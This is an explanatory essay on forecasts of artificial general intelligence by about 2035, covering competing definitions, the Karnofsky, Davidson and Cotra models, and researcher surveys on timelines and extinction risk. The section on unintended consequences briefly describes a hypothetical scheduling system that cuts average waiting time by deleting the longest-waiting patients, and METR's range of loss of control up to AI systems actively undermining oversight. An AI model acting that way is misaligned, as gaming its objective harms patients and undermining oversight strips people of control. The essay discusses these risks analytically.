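# Artificial General Intelligence by 2035 and Its Unintended Consequences

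## What the date and the terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, from writing software to diagnosing illness and running a research project. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and DeepSeek have all said they want to build it. Forecasts of its arrival run from 2027 to the second half of the century, and many give it a substantial chance of existing by about 2035. Some people who expect AGI hope for much faster progress in medicine and science. Others expect lost jobs, or machines that slip out of human control, and much of the harm they fear would be unintended.

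Two people who both say "AGI by 2035" may be picturing different machines. They may also mean different things by the date.

### Three thresholds for AGI

The term "AGI" has never had one meaning. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, takes its earliest definition from Mark Gubrud's 1997 conference paper on international security. Gubrud described systems that rival the human brain and can work in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Other definitions use economic results instead of abilities, either $100 billion in profits or world output growing by 10% a year. These are odd tests of whether AGI exists, because growth could stay low for years after it is built, and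 a company could make the profits without it.

Three definitions matter most here, because forecasters have attached dates to them.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has polled AI researchers since 2016 about "high-level machine intelligence". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) sets the bar at machines that, without human help, do every task to a higher standard than people and for less money. Respondents were told to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a juror, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. The definition is therefore very demanding on range and cost, but it could be met before any firm had put the machines to work. Taken literally, "every task" includes plumbing and nursing, though respondents may not have read it that way. Grace and colleagues suspect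 that some people think of physical work when a question mentions occupations but forget it when a question mentions tasks.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and practised forecasters every month, has a test that reads more like a product specification. It appears in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional, meaning someone better than nine in ten colleagues, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The human standard is performance in 2025, which stops the target from moving as professionals get better with AI's help. "Every" is the severe word: if the machine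 falls short in one desk profession, it has failed. (A footnote on the same page has a different threshold, the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

The third threshold comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the well-known scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* defines AGI as "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", meaning AI that can equal or beat the leading human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, also describe it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. The AI has to match the best people in each field, so performing at the 90th percentile isn't enough. But the definition doesn't set a price or require the AI to be on sale.

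Suppose a company starts selling a system called Alder in 2031. In every desk occupation, Alder outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on 93% of tasks, at twice the cost of human labour. It is still worse than the best tax lawyers and mathematicians, and it can't wire a house. The company later improves Alder until it outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, but this version costs forty times as much as human labour, and the company keeps it in the laboratory.

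| | High-level machine intelligence | Expert panel's test | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the machine must match or beat | Human workers | 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | Top experts |
| At what | Every task | At least 90% of useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Price | Below human labour | At most five times human labour | No limit in the definition |
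| Must it be on sale? | No | Yes | No |
| Alder in 2031 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Improved Alder | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The improved machine is more capable, but it fails the test that the weaker one passed. The three thresholds don't form a single scale on which forecasts can be ranked, because price and availability vary separately from skill.

Looser wording can move the date to the present. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers, defining AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% of them said it already exists. Wording can also push the date out by half a century. AI Impacts asks some respondents about every task and others about every occupation,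 which should mean nearly the same thing. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reported that in the round published in September 2026, the even-odds date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, a gap nobody has explained well.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast of AGI is a curve showing the probability that AGI will have arrived by each future year. Because the probability is cumulative, the curve can rise or stay flat but cannot fall.

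Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2032 and a 50% chance by 2040. Her median forecast is then 2040, which means she thinks AGI is as likely to arrive by that year as to arrive later or never. A newspaper would probably misreport this as "expects AGI in 2040", but she puts only a 25% chance on the whole period from 2033 to 2040. Her probability of AGI by 2035 must lie between 25% and 50%, and a smooth curve through her two numbers puts it at about 35%. That is high enough to worry anyone planning a power grid or a pension system, even though her median is 2040.

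A median date doesn't determine the probability of AGI by 2035. A second forecaster might also give even odds by 2040 but only 5% by 2035, believing that the field needs a breakthrough that will take most of a decade. The first forecaster's 35% is seven times as high, though both have the same median. If AGI hasn't arrived by the start of 2036, that doesn't prove the first forecaster wrong, because an event with a 35% chance fails to happen about two times in three.

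Surveys produce curves of this sort too. Each AI Impacts respondent's answers give three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution (a flexible family of curves that start at zero and rise towards one) to each respondent's pairs, then average the curves. Half the respondents are given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supply the years, while the other half are given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities. If respondents had settled views, the two halves would agree. In 2023, however, the group that supplied years gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the group that supplied probabilities gave even odds within 34. Grace and colleagues don't know which is more accurate, so they weight both equally. A survey median is therefore less precise than it looks, and a shift of a few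 years between rounds means less than a shift of fifteen.

Some forecasts have two steps. Members of the expert panel first give the chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and then give a date assuming that this happens. The median answers, 80% and 2050, together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, although "median 2050" sounds like 50%. The multiplication is rough because the two medians need not come from the same person. The forecast is also of what panelists will say, which is different from whether AGI will exist. For a similar question about rapid AI progress by 2030, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answer as a plain probability. After criticism, according to the discussion under *Introducing LEAP*, it reworded its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario as closest to the truth,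 which does not mean that the scenario had a 23% chance of happening.

Many forecasts also set aside the possibility that people will choose to slow AI development. Lifland and colleagues put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35–65%, assuming "no substantial deliberate slowdown". Grace and colleagues ask respondents to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, which is a broader condition. Forecasters have a decent reason to make such assumptions. The speed of AI progress without intervention depends on chips, money and research, which all have trends they can use, while whether governments or companies will intervene is a political question with few precedents. Lifland and colleagues have a further reason, because they urge a pause in the same post, and lowering their estimate to allow for one would have mixed the danger with the chance that somebody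 heeds their warning.

The cost is that such a number overstates the plain chance. Say the invented forecaster's 50% by 2040 assumes no slowdown. Say she also gives a 30% chance to a serious slowdown, and thinks that AGI by 2040 would then have only a 20% chance. Her overall probability is

0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.41.

Anyone who quotes her 50% as the chance of AGI by 2040 has assumed away the slowdown, perhaps without noticing.

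### Unintended consequences

The sociologist Robert Merton took up the general problem in a 1936 paper on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action. He wanted to know why people who act deliberately so often fail to foresee what follows. Sociologists almost unanimously credit the paper with starting their debate on the subject, according to Mica (2015) in *The “Merton Classification” in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*.

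One cause Merton gave was ignorance. Situations are complex, and learning more about them takes time that people would rather spend on something else. Another was error, especially the habit of assuming that what worked before will work again. A third was the "imperious immediacy of interest", when people want the immediate result so badly that they don't consider what else might follow. An example is a company that rushes out a product because a rival is about to launch. Basic values can have a similar effect when people feel bound to act regardless of the consequences. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced wealth that later eroded the thrift.

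His last source of unintended consequences was the public prediction. Marx forecast that workers would grow steadily poorer. The forecast helped spur them to organise, and their unions then slowed the process. A forecast of AGI in 2027, published with a plea for a pause, could likewise prove wrong because the plea succeeded.

Merton's word was "unanticipated". "Unintended" is broader because it also covers effects that people foresaw but did not intend. Prominent AI researchers and executives have signed a statement, quoted by METR, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If AI caused such a catastrophe by accident, it would be unintended but not unanticipated. Neither word implies harm, and Merton pointed out that unforeseen effects may be welcome.

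When the effects are harmful, it helps to ask whether a machine went wrong. Suppose a hospital tells its scheduling system to reduce the average waiting time, and the system deletes the patients who have waited longest from the list. Neither the hospital nor the developer wanted that. METR calls this kind of failure a malfunction.

Now imagine a few hundred law firms that each hand their routine document work to AI. The work is good, the clients pay less, and each firm stops hiring trainees. Fifteen years on, hardly any lawyers have the experience to check what the machines produce. Every system did what its user asked, and every firm acted sensibly on its own account. The damage came from the sum of the uses, and METR would class it as a systemic risk. (METR treats malicious use separately, since there somebody does want the harm.)

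The two cases call for different remedies. Engineers can test the hospital's system and switch it off until they find the fault. In the law firms nothing is malfunctioning, and a firm that keeps training juniors when its rivals have stopped has higher costs than they do, so the remedy has to be a rule or an agreement that binds all the firms. Real cases may well mix the two. METR describes loss of control as a range, from people passively giving up oversight to AI systems actively undermining it. A hospital that stopped checking the lists after three good years has passively given up oversight before anything malfunctions, so the deletions will go unnoticed for longer.

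### What might persist

Some of these effects would fade in a few years and others might not, and arguments about lasting effects often fail to distinguish between things that last for different reasons. If an AGI designed a vaccine that ended malaria, the lives saved would be a gain in welfare. If governments then set up an agency to ration the computing power behind the discovery, that agency would be an institution. If, after a run of such successes, most people came to believe that a machine's medical judgement should override a patient's wishes, that belief would be a value.

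The gain in welfare lasts as long as the disease stays away, though it counts for less if human researchers would have found the same vaccine ten years later. The agency lasts as long as somebody funds it and others obey it, and it could easily outlive its purpose. The belief can last without the vaccine or the agency, because parents and teachers can hand it on and developers can build it into each new generation of AI. An institution can also keep its name and charter while the values of the people who run it change completely, as has happened at many old universities.

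Lock-in means that a state of affairs becomes extremely stable for a very long time. The fear of it is mainly about institutions and values, whereas most of the hopes for AGI concern welfare. Good evidence that a cured disease would stay cured is therefore very little help in judging whether a bad regime would stay in power.

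## The first estimates for 2036

Forecasts came to use the year 2036 because Holden Karnofsky made a twenty-year prediction about AI in 2016. Karnofsky helped to run Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), a grant-maker that was deciding how much to spend on the risks of AI. He had to judge whether an enormous change from AI was likely enough, and soon enough, to compete with other causes for funding. A round figure of twenty years was adequate for that purpose. Two of his colleagues, Tom Davidson and Ajeya Cotra, later built numerical models and reported results for the same year. Cotra chose it to test Karnofsky's claim, and Davidson kept it partly for "historical reasons".

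### Karnofsky's one in ten

Karnofsky had in mind the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) added more concrete tests, any one of which would be enough. AI might become able to do all the work of the scientists behind some world-changing technology. It might do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016, or more than half of the world's wages, at about the cost of hiring people. Or a technology such as AI surveillance might drive the transition. An AI that sped up biology enormously but couldn't manage a shop would qualify, so transformative AI is mostly easier to achieve than AGI.

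He put the chance by 2036 at at least 10%. He was fairly confident that a much more thorough investigation would also yield at least 10%, and highly confident that it would yield at least 1%.

A survey that Müller and Bostrom published in 2014 gave Karnofsky some support. Leading researchers saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs by 2024 (the median answer) or 2034 (the mean). But Karnofsky thought most people in such surveys answered off the cuff, and he gave more weight to long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They had been drawing up a list of "core open problems", kinds of human reasoning that nobody had yet reproduced in a machine. The list wasn't obviously long, several of the problems might have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Taken together, the subjective odds of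 the people working on the list came to 10% or more.

This argument relies on a search for obstacles that found none, so it is only as good as the search. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were his friends, weren't a representative sample, and might have missed problems. Most of the conversations were undocumented, so he didn't expect to persuade outsiders. He gave meat grown from stem cells no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within the same twenty years, which shows that he didn't assign 10% to everything.

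### Davidson's estimate from past failures

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) estimated the odds of AGI that someone who knew almost nothing about AI should give in 2021. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research is usually taken to have begun. Each year this person hears how much effort has gone into the field and that AGI has not arrived. Davidson defined AGI as AI that could do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

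The obvious tool is a rule Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a try with the same unknown chance of success, and initially assumes that every possible value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures, the chance of success on the next try is 1/(*n* + 2). With 64 failed years, that gives a chance of 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

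Davidson thought this answer much too high, and it is easy to see why. Before any failures the rule gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research, and 91% within the first ten. Counting in months instead of years turns the 91% into 99%, which is absurd. So he kept the updating and replaced the starting point. If the first year's chance was 1 in 300 and *n* years have failed, next year's chance is

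1/(300 + *n*).

After 64 failures, this is 1/364. The chance that the next year also fails is 363/364, the chance that the year after that fails too is 364/365, and so on. Over sixteen years the fractions cancel:

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379.

The chance of AGI by 2036 is whatever remains, 16/379, or about 4%.

Sixty-four years of failure have only lowered the estimate from 1/300 to 1/364. Somebody who starts at 1 in 300 doesn't expect even odds of AGI until about 2255, so they wouldn't be surprised to find no AGI in 2020. Davidson concluded that, within this framework, anyone who gives much less than 5% can't be getting that number from the failures so far, and must have believed at the outset that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

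Nearly everything depends on the 1 in 300, and the evidence for it is thin. Davidson based it on comparisons between AGI and other things that people have tried to do. In one comparison, he listed eleven ambitious technologies that scientists had set out to develop and found a median time to completion of 75 years. He called all of these comparisons fairly weak and accepted anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

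He also tried measuring effort by the total work researchers had done, or by the computing power behind the largest systems. Each percentage rise in either might bring research closer to AGI. Both were growing quickly, so many more "tries" would fit into the years before 2036.

| What counts as a try | Low first chance | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
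| A rise in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Davidson's overall estimate was about 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. The passage of time alone gives the 4%, although people sometimes describe the 8% that way. To get the overall figure, he set initial weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three measures and 10% to AGI being impossible. Averaging the central column with those weights gives 8.1%, but his full calculation also adjusted the weights for the failures so far and allowed for a later start to serious research.

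The method leaves out any evidence about how close researchers are. It treats a machine that can barely recognise a cat the same as one that can write a working program, since neither is AGI. Davidson listed this among the weaknesses and noted that it made his near-term odds too high, because the systems of 2021 were plainly far from AGI. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* made the more basic objection that AI research had no clear-cut "first trial", so giving it a probability made no sense. Davidson answered worries of this kind by saying that the trials needn't be literal. They are a way of spreading probability over the total effort AGI might require, and he argued that other ways of spreading it, with similar inputs, would give similar results. That seems right, but it leaves the 8% as a starting point, to be adjusted after looking at what existing machines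 can do. By 2026, most of the argument was about those machines.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) tried to estimate how far there was to go. She asked readers not to share the report widely because many of the numbers were still changing, but it became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s.

In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she defined transformative AI more strictly than Karnofsky did, as AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. The world economy grows by 2–3% a year, so growth would have to reach 20–30% a year, which would double the economy in under four years.

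In the report, Cotra estimated when a transformative model would arrive by asking how much computation it would take to train one and when somebody would be able to pay for it. Developers train an AI model by having it make an enormous number of attempts at a task and adjusting it after each batch. The computation is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

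She based six estimates of the amount of computation on biology and called them anchors. One was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up. Another was the computation performed by all the animal brains in evolutionary history, on the theory that training might have to repeat what natural selection did. A third used the size of the human genome as a guide to the size of the model. For the other three, which together got 65% of her weight, she assumed a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain, and estimated how much training it would need from the known behaviour of such networks. She gave the six anchors 90% of her weight in total, according to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.

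The three brain-sized networks differed in what Cotra called the horizon, roughly how long the model has to work before it learns whether it did well. Suppose, in round numbers, that the network performs 10¹⁵ operations for each second of its experience and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts one second, training takes

10¹⁵ × 10¹³ × 1 = 10²⁸ FLOP,

or 100,000 times as much as GPT-3. If each example lasts an hour, because the task is something like running an experiment, the bill is 3,600 times higher again. Much of the disagreement about Cotra's report is disagreement about this multiplier.

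To estimate when somebody could pay for enough computation, she projected three trends. Better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a given result, cheaper hardware would provide more computation per dollar, and companies would spend more on their largest training runs. She then compared the largest affordable run in each year with the weighted guesses of how much computation is needed. If the largest affordable run in some future year is 10³⁰ FLOP, and 40% of the weighted guesses lie below that amount, the chance of transformative AI by that year is about 40%.

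In 2020, Cotra estimated a probability of about 15% by 2036 and 50% by about 2050. Scott Alexander's summary of the model in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gave 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### The 2022 revision

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave a personal estimate of 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040. The odds for 2036 had roughly tripled, from 15:85 to 35:65.

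The most important reason was a change in what she thought the first transformative system would have to do. She had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. Now she thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help to build the rest. If human researchers need ten years to get from some point to an AI scientist, and AI developers make the work go ten times faster, it takes one year. Automating one field should also be easier than automating all of them, so a smaller model might do. (Several forecasts of 2025 and 2026 start from this idea.)

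Cotra also lowered her estimate of the horizon, because a model that only has to speed up AI research could learn mostly from code, which is plentiful and comes in short pieces. She had previously assumed that a transformative model must pick up unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and that training it to do so would require long examples. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. Finally, bigger models had kept getting better for two more years, when they might have stopped.

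One commenter doubted the tenfold speed-up, arguing that much AI research is limited more by computing power than by people, and that an automated researcher would still have to wait for experiments to finish. This is a serious objection, and Cotra's update doesn't resolve it. Another commenter pointed to the odd shape of her new curve, which rises by 15 percentage points between 2036 and 2040, but by only 10 over the next decade. Cotra's rough defence was that spending on AI was growing too fast to continue for long, so progress would slow if the boom didn't produce transformative AI.

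She also described the pressures on her forecast. Almost everyone around her expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early. But a large revision would make her earlier self look unreasonable. She couldn't tell what the net effect of these pressures was.

### Do the anchors constrain anything?

The best-known criticism of the method came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the 2000s. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, opened with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted strong AI for around 2010. Cotra's calculation was far more elaborate, but Yudkowsky thought it had the same flaw. He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that you can infer very little about how much one needs from how much the other needs. Researchers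 with a better method might need a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, while those without the right method might fail with any amount. Even carefully measured anchors would therefore not constrain the date. Yudkowsky also believed that Cotra's dates were too late, because people would find new methods well before 2050.

Karnofsky had already answered other sceptics of the report in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He agreed that nobody was likely to build transformative AI by the brute-force training in Cotra's model, and that computing power probably wasn't the only obstacle. But he thought the model could still help bound the date. On Cotra's projections, by 2060 somebody could afford almost the largest training run that anyone had a reason to want, and researchers would have had forty years to work on everything else. He thought it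 would be at least mildly surprising if they still hadn't succeeded. He put the probability of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and two in three by 2100. For 2036 he gave at least 10%, and said he would struggle to sympathise with anyone who went above 50%. He made the same distinction between bounding and pinpointing the date when he replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021.

If computing power becomes abundant, this defence gives a reason to doubt very late dates but not early ones, because a better algorithm can always reduce the computing power needed. Karnofsky had other reasons for his 50% ceiling for 2036, mainly a sense that too many uncertain things would have to go right in fifteen years. That ceiling now looks too low, since Lifland and colleagues give roughly even odds of AGI before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown.

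There is now some evidence that the anchors were not the main problem with Cotra's model. They had always been easy to mock (the evolutionary one treats every animal except nematode worms as negligible). But when Alexander revisited the forecast in February 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he found that the model's dates barely change if you drop every anchor except the one based on a human brain working over hours or days.

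Cotra's error was in the trends she projected. They implied that effective computation, meaning the raw amount adjusted for better algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives growth by a factor of about 600 and the second by a factor of about 140,000. Her estimates for spending and hardware prices were close, but she badly underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected it to increase what each unit of computation could achieve by about 30% a year, and it tripled it. Her main source was a single paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

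In 2023, Davidson had published an extended version of the model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox put the measured growth rates into that version, it gave 2030.

So Yudkowsky was right that the dates were too late, but the new method he expected has not yet appeared. Instead, existing methods improved much faster than Cotra had assumed. Still, 2050 can't be ruled out entirely, because Cotra was predicting a tenfold jump in economic growth, which might come years after AGI. Alexander judged her forecast as a forecast of AGI itself.

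### How company leaders came to name similar dates

By then the people building the systems were naming dates too. In March 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said AGI was "five to 10 years" away, or between 2030 and 2035. In 2011, long before Open Philanthropy took up the question, his DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028, and he gave the same odds in 2023. Legg's reasoning, like Cotra's, began with the growth of computing power.

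The company leaders' views are only partly independent confirmation of the earlier estimates. Amodei, one of the three researchers behind Karnofsky's 10%, went on to lead Anthropic, so his opinion is counted twice. The models aren't independent of each other either. Karnofsky, Davidson and Cotra all worked at Open Philanthropy, and Davidson thanked the other two for comments on his report. Company leaders know things that outsiders don't because they see systems before release, but they also have to raise money from people who want to hear that AGI is close.

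Some of them have since moved to earlier dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a review for the research organisation RAND, drafted mostly by language models and checked by people. It found that leaders of top laboratories expected AGI within one to four years. Models that extrapolate computing power, as Cotra's did, now centre on the 2030s, while the survey of researchers in the review had a median of 2047. All of these forecasts had moved earlier, and Sarma and colleagues considered the shift more credible because the different methods agreed on it.

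Sarma and colleagues were much less satisfied with the methods. AGI forecasters have no body of resolved predictions against which to check their calibration, and nobody has independently validated the most influential models. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the assumptions and compare predictions with results as they come in, as happens with climate models. Crox's check on the growth rates, which came five years after Cotra's draft, is the kind of work they have in mind. Meanwhile, they advise governments to use the forecasts as military planners use scenarios, preparing for an event because it is plausible and would matter a great deal, without first agreeing on its probability.

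## What researchers and forecasters say when polled

Polls gather views from outside the small circle of colleagues who produced the estimates for 2036. AI Impacts surveys researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. The Forecasting Research Institute questions a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has asked specialists how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers and panellists mostly expect AGI later than the heads of AI companies do, but many have underestimated how fast AI would improve.

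### The AI Impacts surveys

In December 2024 Katja Grace's team sent survey invitations to 19,874 email addresses belonging to people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading venues for AI research. About 10%, or 2,052 people, replied, according to Portfolio. The team then removed those it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were 21 months old by then, a delay that matters more in AI than in most fields.

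A low response rate could mean that people who worry about AI were more likely to respond. Grace addresses this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with figures from the 2023 round. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid participants about $50, which gave them a reason to respond regardless of their opinions. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The most useful check is that respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median risk of 5% for extinction or something comparable, the same as everyone else.

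A shortage of people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at conferences, is more likely to have distorted the 2024 round. If these people expect AGI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are too late. The Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic difference between industry experts and others on its own panel, but only 20 panel members worked at five leading companies.

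High-level machine intelligence is the point at which machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The year by which survey respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving has moved earlier in each round, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest. But the latest survey's corresponding date for automating every occupation was 2098.

### Why occupations come 56 years after tasks

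Jobs consist of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating every task and every job ought to be nearly the same, but they were far apart in more than one round of the survey. The gap was 69 years in 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reported the 2016 survey, in which the median respondent gave even odds of AI doing every task within 45 years and of "full automation of labor" within 100.

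In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the two questions went to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. The team assigned the questions at random, so it's very unlikely that the sceptics all happened to get the one about occupations. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap either, since both questions were about what would be feasible.

Grace and colleagues also point out that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for a war or a collapse in research. The 2023 answers suggest that this explains only a small part of the gap. Respondents gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027 and every occupation by 2037, or waits of about four and fourteen years. For a 50% chance, the waits were 24 and 93 years. Fear of disruption should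 affect forecasts little over the next few years and a lot by the end of the century, yet the wait for occupations was about three and a half to four times as long in both cases. Respondents asked about occupations seem to have pictured something much harder, which they would have expected later even without disruption.

Physical work is a better candidate. If people do overlook it when a question mentions only tasks, then 2042 is really a forecast about mental work, and the better guide to AGI. But when the Forecasting Research Institute explicitly left out physical work, its experts still gave a date well after 2042. (They were also dating a product on sale, which may account for a few of the extra years.)

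The order of the questions may matter as much. Before respondents reach the question about all occupations, they estimate when machines will be able to do several particular jobs, including AI researcher. Someone who has just said that AI researchers' work won't be automatable for forty years is unlikely to say that every job will be automatable in twenty. Respondents who get the question about tasks don't see this list first. AI Impacts could easily test for this effect by putting the same list before both questions.

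For now, neither date should be treated as the researchers' forecast. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the 2023 answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. The choice of question also makes a large difference for 2035. Linear interpolation between the 2023 figures for tasks gives a chance of about 26% by then, while the chance for occupations was below 10%. The December 2024 answers would presumably raise both.

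### What the researchers fear

The survey's most quoted figure concerns the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% in December 2024, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was 18.3%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Other respondents answered a version limited to the next 100 years, or one about disasters resulting from human inability to control AI. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

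AI Impacts can't say how much of this is literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and a future where people live comfortably but have permanently lost all say over their affairs could also count. The distinction matters because stopping machines from killing people is a different task from keeping people in charge of their institutions. IDM, an Australian trade publication, reports that an earlier Forecasting Research Institute tournament produced an estimate of about a 3% chance of extinction from AI this century.

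Answers about rare events also depend on the form of the question. Grace describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of small risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace replies that only one experiment has found this effect, and that a person with a minuscule chance in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. This is a good reason to think respondents meant what they wrote, but it doesn't show that they are good judges of the risk.

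The researchers' disagreement about the risk from AI is a reason to doubt their judgment of it. A quarter of them put the risk at 1% or less and a quarter put it at 25% or more, and Hanania concluded in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the field can't agree on anything. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, which is to reduce the chance by a few orders of magnitude. But the researchers don't agree on policy either. In Portfolio's account, 72% wanted more research on AI safety, but when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace.

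More of them worry about less exotic harms. When asked about the next thirty years, 83% thought that AI making it easier to spread false information, for example with deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern. 77% thought the same about large-scale manipulation of public opinion, and 46% about a powerful AI with badly set goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. These results don't conflict with the median of 10%, because people can think a disaster has a one in ten chance and still worry more about something that happens every day.

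### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel has about 340 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events, and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, defined as a commercially available system that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a 50% chance by 2047.

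Multiplying the 80% by the 25% gives about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the chance by 2035 must be lower. The panel's answers also suggest that the overall chance won't reach 50% until after 2050. That would take a conditional probability of 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. A straight line between the figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2058.

Multiplying medians is only a shortcut, and an invented panel of three shows how it can go wrong.

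| Panellist | AGI before 2100 | By 2039, if it happens | By 2039 overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 95% | 60% | 57% |
| Economist | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| Lawyer | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Median | 80% | 25% | 10% |

Multiplying the two medians gives 20%, but the median of the panellists' own overall probabilities is 10%. One median came from the economist and the other from the lawyer, so the 20% doesn't describe any one panellist. Multiplying the medians would have given the exact answer if the people surest that AGI will come had also expected it soonest, because the same person would then have been in the middle of both columns. Real panellists probably tend to follow that pattern, so 20% is unlikely to be wildly wrong.

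Forecasters answering this question are also predicting how the panel will vote. A vote can settle the forecast without anyone having to test a machine in every desk occupation. But panellists might be slow to acknowledge that AGI has arrived, or an impressive product might persuade them too early. The institute plans monthly survey waves only through 2028, so somebody would have to assemble another panel to settle the question in 2050.

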